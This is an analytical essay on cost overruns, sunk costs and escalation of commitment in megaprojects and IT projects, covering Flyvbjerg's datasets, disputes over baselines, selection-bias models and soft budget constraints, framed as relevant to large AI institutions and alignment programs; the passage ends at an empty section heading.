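# Cost overruns and escalation of commitment: the risks of large upfront bets on AI institutions and alignment programs

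## What a large upfront bet is, and three ways it can go wrong

A large upfront bet is a decision to commit money, people and authority to a single undertaking before anyone can know whether it will succeed, on a scale that makes the decision expensive to reverse. Governments have made most of the famous ones, including the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bomb, and the Apollo program, which landed people on the Moon. According to Flyvbjerg (2014), these two raised the cost of the largest projects from millions of dollars to billions. His paper, *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, describes a megaproject as a complex venture that typically costs a billion dollars or more, takes many years and involves many public and private parties. Examples include railways, dams, particle accelerators, weapons programs and national computer systems.

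Plans for artificial intelligence now include similar commitments. Some people propose new international institutions to build, inspect or restrict advanced AI systems. Others want large programs of alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Either might need staff, computing equipment and a treaty or long-term budget before it produced anything useful. Few such projects have been completed, but there are decades of data on the cost of bridges, railways and dams, and many experiments on why people keep paying for failing ventures. It is unclear how much of that evidence applies to AI. It may apply unevenly, because an institution with a treaty and a building may be harder to stop than a research program that can drop one line of work and take up another.

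### Small steps and thresholds

The classic argument against large bets in public policy comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator in charge of inflation policy. To plan comprehensively, the administrator would have to rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then compare every possible policy, including the abolition of markets. Nobody can do this. Lindblom's alternative was to pursue a few goals at a time, compare a few policies close to the existing one, and correct the result with experience, which keeps mistakes small. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, separates Lindblom's attack on comprehensive planning from his case for small steps, and judges that the attack has stood up well. But the impossibility of planning everything does not show that small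 steps can reach every goal.

Schulman (1975) made that reply in *Nonincremental Policy Making*. He argued that some policies are indivisible because they have a threshold goal, and yield little or nothing until the effort reaches a minimum scale. His main case was crewed space exploration, where a small fraction of a Moon program would not achieve any part of a landing. In *Large-scale policy making* (1980), Schulman argued that many public undertakings fail because governments apply too few political and organizational resources for the scale of the objective. But the book also dealt with the hazards of working at that scale. The most relevant one here, drawn out by Perkins (1998) in *Knowing When and How to Stop*, is that large policies grow rigid because the people in charge come to see even a small change as an admission of error.

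A sponsor with a threshold goal does not necessarily have to promise all the money at once. A government that wants a tunnel can pay for a geological survey, then a design, and only then for digging, with a chance to stop at each point. Someone who defends a single large commitment because half measures achieve nothing therefore also has to explain why the decision cannot be made in stages. The reason could be that partners will not join without assurance that the others will stay, or that the equipment is useless until complete.

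### Cost overrun and the choice of baseline

A cost overrun is the gap between what a project cost and what its planners estimated, as a share of the estimate:

*cost overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost*

The estimate and the final cost should be in constant prices, so that general inflation isn't counted as forecasting error. A tunnel estimated at 10 that ends up costing 17, in the same prices, has an overrun of 70 percent. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, applied this measure to 258 transport projects. They call it "cost escalation", which is easy to confuse with escalation of commitment, the term for continuing to invest in a project after learning that it is going badly.

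The formula doesn't specify which estimate to use as the baseline. Planners produce many: one in early planning, one when a parliament approves the project, and others at tender and at contract. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors use the estimate at the decision to build because decision makers relied on it. Promoters object that such an early figure is bound to be rough. The researchers reply that roughness alone would produce errors in both directions, whereas the errors they found run mostly in one.

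Another objection is that projects change after the first estimate. The Blue Line, a light railway in Los Angeles, gained safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences, so its first estimate and final cost are for two different railways. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters routinely leave out costs they could have foreseen, because a project that looks cheap is more likely to be approved. This is a good answer if the issue is whether legislators had honest numbers, but a weaker one if the overrun is treated as waste, since a safer railway is worth more than the one originally planned.

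The size of a cost overrun can depend heavily on the baseline. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) splits each project's history at the start of construction. Between the formal decision to build and that point, costs rose by an average of 19.7 percent. During construction they came in 4.5 percent under the estimate, so an audit that covered only construction would have reported a small saving.

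Even the formal decision may come too late to serve as a fair baseline. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes the formal decision from the "real" one, the point at which the parties have in practice committed themselves. It examines the Betuweroute, a freight railway of about 160 kilometres running inland from the port of Rotterdam. The line entered a national transport plan in 1990, officially as an indication rather than a decision. Yet the Dutch railway company studied only how to carry out that one scheme, the government agreed on the connection with Germany, and nobody fully examined moving more freight by inland waterway. The lower house approved the line in 1994, and the decision to build followed in 1996, after a reconsideration that changed nothing. Cost estimates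 are usually lower at the real decision than at the formal one, so measuring an overrun from the formal decision tends to understate it.

The Betuweroute illustrates lock-in, which occurs when a commitment has become hard to leave for legal, political, technical or organizational reasons. (Cantarelli and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for over-commitment to an inefficient project, which makes lock-in harmful by definition.) Leaving is hard partly because of the number of people involved. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Perkins quotes, observed that agreements are harder to change than individual decisions because whoever wants out must persuade everyone else who agreed.

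### When to continue

By the time anyone notices an overrun, much of the money is a sunk cost, meaning it has been spent and no later decision can recover it. Time and effort can be sunk too. According to standard economics, a project should continue if its expected remaining benefit exceeds its expected remaining cost, and stop otherwise, regardless of what has already been spent.

Suppose a project has a budget of 10 and will be worth 12 when complete, but nothing if left unfinished. The sponsor has spent 9, and the engineers report that finishing will cost 8 more. The total cost will be 17, so in hindsight the sponsor should not have started. But the sponsor should still finish, because spending 8 more buys something worth 12. If finishing cost 13 more, the sponsor should stop.

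| Still needed | Final cost | Net result if finished | Net result if stopped now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 | −5 | −9 |
| 13 | 22 | −10 | −9 |

Every outcome in the table is a loss, and the rule only selects the smaller one. A terrible balance sheet therefore doesn't prove that completing the project was a mistake.

Remaining cost has to include everything that differs between continuing and stopping. If cancellation would trigger penalties of 2, finishing is worthwhile up to a further cost of 14, so the project that needs 13 more should go ahead after all. If instead the sponsor could stop and sell the site for 5, finishing means giving up that 5 as well as spending 8, and the total of 13 is more than the finished project is worth. Remaining cost also includes the value of other uses of the money and staff. If the budget allows only one of two projects, the sponsor should not finish this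 one for a net gain of 4 when the other would bring a net gain of 6.

Past spending is irrelevant as a cost, but it can still show how reliable the forecasts are. The engineers in the example first said 10, and the true figure now looks like 17, an overrun of 70 percent. If their new estimate of 8 is too low by the same proportion, the project needs another 13.6, and the sponsor should stop. A sponsor who takes each new estimate at face value can follow the rule and still pay several times what the project is worth, because each further 8 looks justified when it is requested.

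Threshold goals make this trap worse. In a program to repair a hundred bridges, the first fifty are already useful when they are finished, and the sponsor can judge the rest on their merits. A single tunnel provides no benefit until its last section opens, while the remaining cost, at least on paper, keeps shrinking. The argument for continuing therefore gets stronger with every payment, if the estimates are honest.

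Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. The organizational researchers Barry Staw and Jerry Ross, whose work Perkins summarizes, add that more money, time or effort might still turn things around. So escalation is not always a mistake. A sponsor who pays the further 8 in the example is escalating, and is right to. The sunk-cost fallacy, often called the Concorde fallacy after the Anglo-French airliner, is the narrower error of continuing to spend *because* of what one has already spent.

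### Three claims and the evidence each needs

A large project can cost more than promised, its sponsors can keep it going when it is failing, and it can end without anyone answering for the result. Critics tend to treat these three problems as one, but any of them can occur without the others. A project may overrun and still be worth finishing, as in the example above, and a ministry may meet its budget only because it padded the estimate and nobody checked.

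The claim about overruns is the easiest to test. The test requires a large number of finished projects, chosen without regard to how they turned out, with a common baseline and reliable accounts. Such data can show whether forecasts are too low and by how much, but not whether the projects were mistakes. A project that was forecast to cost 10 and ends up costing 17 is still a good investment if its benefits are worth 30.

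A database of finished projects can't show that sponsors persist with failing projects, because it leaves out every project that someone stopped. To show that, a researcher needs a set of projects in trouble, a count of how many ended, and some record of the remaining costs and benefits expected when the sponsor chose. Experiments can help test whether past spending is the cause, by varying how much people have already spent while holding the prospects fixed. Flyvbjerg asserts that early over-commitment leads to escalation later, so that megaprojects "fail slow" where other ventures fail fast. He cites three works, including a study by Cantarelli and colleagues of two Dutch railways, both of which were built. These cases can show how lock-in arises, but not how often sponsors abandon projects.

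It can also be unclear whether a project is failing. Perkins recounts the case of a Catholic boys' high school in Los Angeles that the archdiocese tried to sell because it had too few pupils. The school was failing by its accounts, but ninety percent of its Latino alumni had gone on to college, and the archdiocese gave in after eighteen months of protest. Whether keeping the school open was escalation depends on how failure is measured, so a study of continuation has to choose its measure before looking at who continued.

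*Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003) names lack of accountability and inadequate deliberation about risk as the main causes of the paradox that governments and companies build more and more megaprojects although many perform badly. Accountability here includes not only elections but also a continuing dialogue between policy makers and civil society, and institutions that check one another. Evidence for the claim about accountability would therefore cover whether an auditor, court or parliament had the power to question the forecasters and sponsors, whether it used that power in time, and whether anyone's job, pay or next contract depended on the answers.

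The losses of people who relied on a forecast do not show what happened to the people who made it. Eurotunnel, the private owner of the Channel Tunnel, told investors that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80 percent over budget, and many of the investors lost their money when the company became insolvent. An official Dutch committee did investigate the Betuweroute at length, and reported in 2004, eight years after the decision to build. Showing that missing accountability causes poor performance would require comparing projects under strong and weak oversight, because honest over-optimism would explain a long record of overruns just as well.

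## What project databases show about overruns

### Roads, railways and tunnels

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl's 258 transport projects span 70 years and 20 countries on five continents. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) reports that the railways cost on average 44.7 percent more than estimated, the bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and the roads 20.4 percent more. These figures are in constant prices and measured from the decision to build. Overruns were no smaller at the end of the 70 years than at the start, despite decades of spending on better data and forecasting methods.

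*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average overrun across the whole sample was 28 percent and that 86 percent of the projects went over budget. The average project cost $349 million, about a third of the usual threshold for a megaproject. Flyvbjerg's claim that nine out of ten megaprojects go over budget rests largely on this sample, so it is really a finding about large transport projects.

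A cost overrun does less harm if the benefits also exceed the forecast. Traffic is a rough measure of a transport project's benefits, and Flyvbjerg compares actual with forecast traffic for 208 projects in 14 countries. Railways carried 51.4 percent fewer passengers than forecast on average. Roads carried 9.5 percent more vehicles, although half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20 percent in either direction. A railway with both average errors would cost 1.45 times its estimate and carry 0.49 times its expected passengers, so its cost per passenger would be about three times the forecast. For an average road, the cost per vehicle would be only about 10 percent above the forecast. These figures are approximate because the cost and traffic averages come from different samples, but the gap between rail and road is far too large for that to explain.

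Later work covered more projects and more types of project. Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester assembled cost and benefit data for 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2021). Their sample includes dams, power plants, buildings and bus systems as well as roads and railways. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, their paper, describes cost-benefit analysis as "broken" in its subtitle. Data on both costs and benefits are useful because an analysis with badly wrong costs could still rank projects correctly if its benefits were wrong by a similar factor in the same direction. In the rail figures, the errors run in opposite directions. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that a sample of the same size, covering both costs and benefits, confirmed the 2002 results.

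The most quoted numbers come from a still broader database that Flyvbjerg built at Oxford. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, an article in strategy+business, takes them from a book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner. Only 8.5 percent of projects met both their budget and their schedule, and fewer than 1 percent also delivered the promised benefits. These counts treat a project that opens a week late as a failure, the same as one that costs three times its estimate, so they show that complete success is rare but don't measure how large the overruns were. The mean overrun in the database is 62 percent, more than double the figure for the 258 transport projects, probably because the mix of projects is so different.

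### Fat tails in IT projects

A mean overrun of 62 percent could describe a thousand projects that each overran by about 62 percent, or a thousand that mostly finished near budget while a few cost many times their estimates. The second distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average.

Information technology (IT) projects follow this pattern. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) analyzed 1,471 of them and found an average overrun of 27 percent, with one project in six overrunning by 200 percent on average. That sixth adds about 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other projects must have averaged slightly under budget. Similarly, *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that the typical public-sector project had no cost overrun, but 18 percent overran by more than 25 percent.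 With thin tails, about 99 percent of projects would have finished between 30 percent under budget and 25 percent over.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses a much larger sample of 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. It compares actual cost with the estimate in the final business case for the 4,677 projects with both figures. The median project finished on budget, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8. The highest ratio came from a small workflow customization project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

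The researchers fitted a power law to the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimates. Let *x* be the ratio of actual to estimated cost and *x₀* the ratio at which the tail begins, in this case 2. Among the projects in the tail, a power law predicts that

*share of projects above x = (x₀ ÷ x)ᵃ*

The exponent *a* is the tail parameter, and a smaller *a* means a fatter tail. The mean is finite only if *a* is greater than 1, and the variance only if *a* is greater than 2.

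The 2022 paper instead reports the exponent of the probability density, which is *a* plus one, so its published value of 2.3 corresponds to a tail parameter of 1.3. At 1.3, about 41 percent of the projects that cost at least twice their estimates cost at least four times their estimates, and 5 percent cost at least twenty times. The average project in this tail costs 8.7 times its estimate. Only about one project in ten is in the tail, but these projects raise the mean ratio of cost to estimate for the whole sample to roughly 1.8.

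Statistical tests rejected the lognormal distribution, a common alternative with a thinner tail, but did not reject the power law. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the extreme overruns arise when problems in one component spread to others that depend on it.

It is less clear whether the result applies to very large projects. The median estimate was $0.7 million and the largest was about $594 million, so no project with a listed estimate was a megaproject when its sponsor approved it. The researchers split the sample into thirds by size and found similar tails in each, which is evidence that sloppy budgeting of tiny projects did not produce the whole effect. But even the top third consists mostly of projects far smaller than an AI institution with a budget in the billions.

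### What an infinite mean can signify

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares IT with 22 other types of project and finds that only IT has a tail parameter of 1 or less, which implies an infinite mean. Percival's summary of the paper gives the value as 0.92, estimated from 5,360 IT projects in a total sample of 11,011. IT projects went over budget relatively rarely, at about 41 percent, compared with 97 percent of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games in the data. But the 18 percent of IT projects that overran by more than half had an average overrun of 453 percent.

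On a common scale, the 2022 paper's best estimate of the tail parameter is 1.3 and the 2025 paper's is 0.92. IT overruns have a finite mean only if the parameter is above 1, so the two estimates imply different answers, but the disagreement is weaker than it looks. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues repeated their 2022 estimate on resampled data, the parameter averaged 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20, which put 1 less than two standard deviations away. They also found values below 1 if they started the tail anywhere between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimated cost. From that range they concluded that the average IT overrun "does not exist", although their own best fit implies that it does. By their fitted curve, only about a hundred projects lie beyond 7.1, which is few for so strong a conclusion.

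The later paper is not an independent check either. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Mark Keil worked on both papers, and the numbers of IT projects are so close that the samples probably overlap. The evidence supports a tail parameter near 1 but doesn't establish whether it is above or below 1.

The term "infinite mean" describes how averages behave as data accumulate; no sponsor can spend an infinite amount. With a tail parameter of 1.3, a sample ten times as large should contain a worst case about six times as bad. Because the worst case grows more slowly than the sample, it counts for less and less in the average, which settles down. With 0.92, the worst case should be about twelve times as bad, so the average keeps climbing as researchers add projects. The next disaster could then easily make the historical average obsolete as a basis for budgeting.

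In practice, sponsors can also cancel projects. Suppose the tail begins at twice the estimate and sponsors abandon any project once spending reaches a fixed ceiling. The table gives the average spending on a project in the tail, as a multiple of its estimate, including money lost on abandoned projects.

| Sponsors stop at | Tail parameter 1.3 | Tail parameter 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the estimate | 3.6 | 3.9 |
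| 20 times | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| 200 times | 7.0 | 13.1 |
| 2,000 times | 7.8 | 20.4 |
| Never | 8.7 | No finite average |

It hardly matters which paper is right if a sponsor will stop at five times the estimate, but it matters a great deal if the sponsor will pay almost anything to finish. An infinite mean is therefore best read as a warning that a project's expected cost depends on when its sponsor would give up, which can't be learned from a record of other people's overruns.

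### The dispute over baselines

The transport figures have drawn unusually hostile criticism. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) called the conclusions of the 2002 study "akin to being fake news". They objected to its explanation of overruns as the product of optimism or deceit. They also argued that measuring from the estimate at the decision to build starts too early and inflates the results, and that researchers should measure from the award of the construction contract.

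Overruns do look smaller when measured that way. In *Off the Rails*, Love, Zhou and colleagues examined 16 Australian rail projects that one contractor carried out between 2011 and 2014. They reported a mean overrun of 23 percent from contract award, about half of Flyvbjerg's figure for rail, and attributed 99 percent of the increase to changes in scope.

But the two percentages don't use the same formula. The largest overrun in the Australian sample, 96.73 percent, is for a contract at an iron ore mine that grew from 1.2 million to 36.7 million Australian dollars. That percentage is the increase divided by the final cost. The usual definition divides by the original contract value, which gives an overrun of about 2,960 percent. This one project would then lift the mean for all 16 above 180 percent, so the 23 percent figure is poor evidence that rail projects mostly keep to their contracts.

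The mine also shows how much a measured overrun can depend on the baseline. The owner first hired the contractor only to prepare the site, then added new works to the existing contract because it was in a hurry to ship ore. Measured from the original contract, the overrun is close to 3,000 percent. If the owner had signed a new contract for the enlarged job and the contractor had kept to it, the owner would have spent the same money for the same works, but the overrun from that second contract would have been zero.

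Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on the question. They agreed that contractors should be judged from contract award, but they were studying the quality of the figures behind the decision to build. They also pointed out that an earlier study by Love, which measured from contract award, had still found overruns in 95 percent of 58 Australian transport projects.

Their reply also criticizes another low estimate, from the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank. Most of the institute's findings were based on 542 projects in a consultancy's database, of which 34 percent had overruns. Early costs were missing for 68 percent of the projects, and the institute assumed that these had no early overrun. It also removed 56 projects with very large overruns as outliers, although in fat-tailed data such extremes account for much of the average. Of 51 other projects,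 whose data the institute's researchers collected by hand, 65 percent overran, by an average of 52 percent.

The baseline does not explain every difference between studies. Love and colleagues cite average rail overruns of 50 percent in the United States, 17 percent in Sweden and 10.6 percent in the Netherlands, and consider the choice of baseline a primary reason for the spread. But the Dutch figure and Flyvbjerg's 44.7 percent are both measured from the formal decision to build. Countries evidently differ in how they plan or build railways, so a worldwide average can mislead a government with an unusually good or bad record.

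Researchers agree more about the shape of the distribution. In *Determining the probability of project cost overruns*, Love, Wang and colleagues studied 276 Australian construction and engineering projects, again measuring overruns from contract award. The best fit was a Fréchet distribution, which has a fat upper tail, like a power law. So extreme overruns also appear in the critics' data, even with their preferred baseline.

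The dispute continued when Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the data behind the optimism explanation rest on "methodological artifacts". For large upfront bets, however, Flyvbjerg's side has the better argument about the baseline, because the public commits itself at the decision to build. In 2008, for example, Honolulu's rail line was expected to cost 4 billion dollars, and by 2016 forecasters expected it to exceed 10 billion. A study of its construction contracts could show whether the builders kept their promises, but it might not account for the full increase over the 4 billion dollars that supporters had originally been told to expect.

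### What the samples leave out

None of these databases is a random sample of projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge this for the transport data and argue that the true overruns are probably larger. Organizations that keep good records also tend to manage projects better, managers with embarrassing results have a reason to withhold them, and managers who share data can choose whichever estimate makes them look best.

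This is plausible, but a bias in the other direction is also possible, because auditors and researchers often study projects that have gone wrong. Of the American highway studies that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited, one in Utah sought out unusually large overruns, and one in Florida included only projects that had run over in both cost and time. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors say they exclude such studies from their data, but outsiders can't easily check how well they screened the rest, because organizations often supply figures in confidence.

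The IT sample has a similar weakness, since only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part. But about half of the projects came from United States federal agencies through freedom of information requests, which the agencies could not simply decline. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between the tails of the two groups, which makes it less likely that the firms' willingness to share data created the pattern.

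Canceled projects are a harder problem. The 2022 IT study excluded them because organizations seldom track their final performance, and it argues that including them would make the record worse. Including them would certainly lower the share of projects that succeeded, but the effect on measured cost overruns is less obvious. If a sponsor cancels a project after spending $4 million of a $10 million budget, the formula gives a 60 percent underrun even though the project delivered nothing. To complete the data, a researcher would need to know what the finished project would have cost, which usually nobody knows.

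The absence of cancelled projects may also distort the tail of the data. If sponsors tend to cancel the projects heading for the highest costs, the databases will contain fewer extreme overruns than they would if every project were finished. An organization that cancels early will then look more accurate than one that presses on, even if its initial estimates were just as wrong. The databases can't show how much of the difference between IT and, say, nuclear power comes from forecasting and how much comes from how sponsors decide which projects to finish.

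Even a complete record of costs would not show which projects were worth building. The Channel Tunnel's construction went 80 percent over budget. Flyvbjerg reports that its financing costs ran 140 percent over, its revenues were half the forecast, and the return on the investment was minus 14.5 percent a year. A later evaluation by Anguera concluded that the British economy would have been better off without the tunnel. The construction overrun alone could not have established this, since much depended on how many people and how much freight went through.

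The Sydney Opera House went 1,400 percent over budget, far more than the tunnel. Flyvbjerg lists it among the worst overruns, and in the same paper cites it as an example of the beauty that attracts people to very large projects. Judging whether it was a mistake would require estimating what the building has been worth to Sydney and its visitors, and what else the city might have done with the money.

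## Why projects overrun and get refinanced: the models

Data on overruns can't show what causes them, because honest and dishonest forecasters can produce the same figures. But the explanations make different predictions about which projects will overrun most and who will insist on finishing them.

### Optimism and misrepresentation

Optimism bias is the tendency to overestimate the chance of success and overlook ways a plan could go wrong, so an optimistic sponsor believes their own low estimate of the cost. Strategic misrepresentation occurs when a sponsor deliberately understates a project's costs or exaggerates its benefits to win approval. A sponsor who misrepresents the cost either has a higher estimate or has deliberately avoided asking for one.

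In 2002, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl attributed cost overruns to deception, largely by elimination. They ruled out honest technical error because the estimates were mostly too low, rather than wrong in both directions. They rejected optimism because planners should have learned from earlier overruns, yet overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. Flyvbjerg also describes people with motives to deceive, such as engineers who want to build the longest bridge, politicians who want a monument to themselves, and companies and trade unions that want the money and the jobs.

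But the argument from learning is weak. In the same paper, Flyvbjerg observes that the leaders of megaprojects often lack deep experience, keep changing during the project, and tend to see their project as unique, so the record of other projects seems irrelevant to them. With leaders like these, optimism could persist for 70 years. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, notes that Flyvbjerg's later papers do treat optimism as the main cause. He adds that optimists are presumably more likely to become project managers.

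Misrepresentation should be worst where the forecaster gains from approval and someone else pays for the overrun. In Sweden, the Transport Administration both plans and builds the national roads and railways, and its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects. Eliasson, who is affiliated with the agency, sees no reason for it to understate costs systematically. Yet its estimates rose by almost 60 percent on average between when a project entered the national investment plan and when it was ready for construction. Some dishonesty may still have come from outside the agency. Towns and industries that want a railway have an incentive to oversell it, and the government sometimes orders a project into the plan before anyone has assessed its cost in detail. But the Swedish figures suggest that large increases can occur even when the estimators have little to gain from a low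 number.

Costs rose by 20 percent or less in half of the Swedish projects, and the most common change was close to zero, so a minority with very large increases produced most of the average increase. Eliasson infers that early estimates give a project's most likely cost rather than its average cost. Suppose a tunnel has a 70 percent chance of costing 10 and a 30 percent chance of hitting bad rock and costing 20. The most likely cost is 10, but the average is 13. A forecaster who always reports the most likely cost will be right seven times in ten, but the tunnels will overrun by 30 percent on average. Whether this counts as optimism is partly a matter of definition, since an optimistic forecaster would also leave out the risk of bad rock.

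### Selection without bias

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that overruns can arise even if nobody is optimistic or dishonest. Governments favor projects that look cheap, and a project can look cheap either because it is cheap or because someone underestimated its cost. The projects they choose are therefore more likely to have underestimated costs than the ones they reject.

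Imagine ten rival projects that would each cost exactly 100. The estimate for each is 80, 100 or 120, with equal probability, and the government picks the project with the lowest estimate. The chance that at least one of the ten has an estimate of 80 is

*1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 98 percent*

So the winner almost always has an estimate of 80 and a true cost of 100, a 25 percent overrun. Including the rare cases where the lowest estimate is 100 or 120, the average overrun is 24.6 percent. With only two competing projects, it would be about 12 percent. The government never discovers that its forecasters are unbiased, because nobody builds the nine losing projects, whose estimates were slightly too high on average. Economists who study auctions call the same effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

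In the general model, a project has a true payoff *X*, and forecasters predict a payoff *Y*. The forecasts are unbiased, so the average of *Y − X* across all candidates is zero. A decision maker is more likely to approve a project the further *Y* lies above some cutoff. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that the average of *Y − X* among the approved projects must then be positive, so these projects disappoint on average. This happens even if forecasts only influence the decision and don't fully determine it.

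A second, less intuitive result is that if a government responds to overruns by requiring a higher predicted payoff, the projects it approves will fall further short of their predictions. A higher bar makes it more likely that a project was approved because its forecast happened to be too high. The approved projects are still better on average, since good projects are also more likely to clear the bar.

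To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for places in the Swedish plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 proposals with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the selected projects overran by about 15 percent. At 50 percent, they overran by about 30 percent. In a larger simulated pool where only one proposal in ten won a place, errors of 40 percent led to an average overrun of almost 40 percent. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50 percent, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size.

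That doesn't show that selection caused the overruns, because the researchers assumed the size of the errors rather than measuring it. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion. Selection also requires decision-makers to choose among projects partly on the basis of forecasts. Studies of Swedish and Norwegian road planning in the 1990s found little or no sign that governments chose projects by their ratio of benefits to costs. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that money is nearly always scarce enough for predicted cost to count, and that planners discard many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate. That is plausible, but it would mean that much of the selection happens at a stage that leaves few records. Planners of the Betuweroute, a Dutch freight railway, studied only one scheme in earnest, and there was no list of rivals by the time parliament voted.

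The explanations differ most on projects that were never built. If forecasters are optimistic or dishonest, their cost estimates for rejected projects should also be too low, whereas if selection explains all the overruns, those estimates should be slightly too high. An independent team could re-estimate the costs of both built and rejected projects and compare the results with the original estimates.

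Other tests are harder to interpret. If selection causes overruns, they should be larger where more projects compete, but competition also gives sponsors more reason to lie. Research that Eliasson cites found that overruns fell sharply after Norway brought in outside reviewers to check early estimates. The reviewers might have exposed wishful thinking or lies, but they could also have reduced random error, which would shrink the selection effect.

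Eliasson considers the exact mix of causes less important than the habit of treating early decisions as final. A Swedish project formally has to pass three government decisions before construction starts, but the government rarely cancels a project once it has entered the plan. A municipality whose cooperation the project needs can therefore demand expensive additions, and managers have little reason to look for a cheaper design as long as they stay within the first estimate. A commitment that nobody expects the government to reconsider can raise the final cost even if the first estimate was unbiased.

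### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe the position of state-owned firms under socialism. Their managers knew that the state would cover any losses, so they paid little attention to whether the firm made money. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003) later treated the soft budget constraint as a problem that can arise wherever one organization expects another to rescue it.

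Most early explanations of why failing projects get refinanced were political. For example, governments rescued firms to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* that a funder who cares only about profit can also end up refinancing a bad project. Suppose a project needs 10 now and 10 later, and then returns 12. It is a bad investment at the start because it loses 8 overall. But once the first 10 is spent, finishing is better than stopping, which would lose 10.

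The funder would refuse a slow project if it could recognize one, but in the model only the sponsor knows at the outset whether a project is slow. Good projects finish with the first 10, and the funder learns which kind it has only after spending that money. The sponsor of a slow project gains if it is completed, perhaps through salary or reputation, but loses if the funder stops it halfway. Such sponsors therefore apply only if they expect refinancing, which they do when the funder is known to reason correctly about sunk costs.

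The funder may keep lending despite this. Suppose good projects return 15, for a gain of 5, and three quarters of applicants are good. The average gain is then 1.75 per applicant, even with a loss of 8 on each slow project. If the funder could credibly promise never to pay the second 10, sponsors of slow projects would stay away and the losses would disappear. But nobody believes the promise, because the funder would save 2 by breaking it. No one in this model commits the sunk-cost fallacy. A funder who irrationally refused to finish any late project would do better, if sponsors knew about the refusal in advance.

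Dewatripont and Maskin point out that legal threats against a project's sponsors may not be credible if the funder needs the same people to complete the work. This can also weaken accountability, because the people most responsible for a bad forecast may be the hardest to dismiss while the project still depends on them.

Public funders face a worse version of the problem if they care about everyone affected. Suppose that finishing a project would cost another 10 and return only 9. A bank would stop, but a government that also counted a benefit of 3 to the project's staff would value finishing at 12 and pay. Each such rescue may be humane and sensible, but the expectation of rescue attracts more projects that should never have started.

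Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to divide the money between funders. Suppose the first funder has only 10, so a slow project must get its second 10 from a second funder. The first funder's supervision affects whether the completed project succeeds, but the second funder can't observe how careful it was.

Suppose the completed project pays 40 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Supervision that produces a probability of success *p* costs 33.3*p*². A single funder, who keeps the whole 40, maximizes its expected return at *p* = 0.6. The expected payment is then 24 and the supervision costs 12, so the expected return is 12, as in the earlier example.

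A second funder who expected a 60 percent chance of success would lend 10 in exchange for 16.7 of the 40. The first funder would then keep only 23.3, and would supervise just enough for a 35 percent chance of success. The second funder would therefore need 28.6, which would weaken supervision again and lower the chance to 17 percent. The second funder would then need more than the entire 40, so no second funder lends. Sponsors of slow projects can foresee this and don't apply.

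In the general model, splitting the money between two funders works as a deterrent when the expected return from finishing, after paying for supervision, exceeds the second installment with one funder but is below it with two. If finishing is worthwhile in both cases, splitting the money doesn't deter anyone and only makes supervision worse.

A hard budget constraint can also do serious harm when a goal has a threshold, because it can rule out projects that justify a large commitment. A project that needs 10 now and 10 later might return 30, but small funders who can't verify its quality may refuse the second payment. Capable sponsors will then choose quick projects with modest returns. Dewatripont and Maskin show that an economy can settle into a pattern where small funders finance only short projects, or one where large funders finance valuable long projects and accept losses on some bad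 ones. The second pattern can leave everyone better off, so a hard budget constraint is not always an improvement.

Having many funders doesn't guarantee discipline either. It can make refinancing harder because more parties have to agree, but Kenneth Arrow observed that more parties also make an agreement harder to leave. Disagreement stops a project if every funder must approve the next payment, but keeps it going if a treaty has already committed the payments and members need one another's consent to withdraw.

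### Managers with reputations to protect

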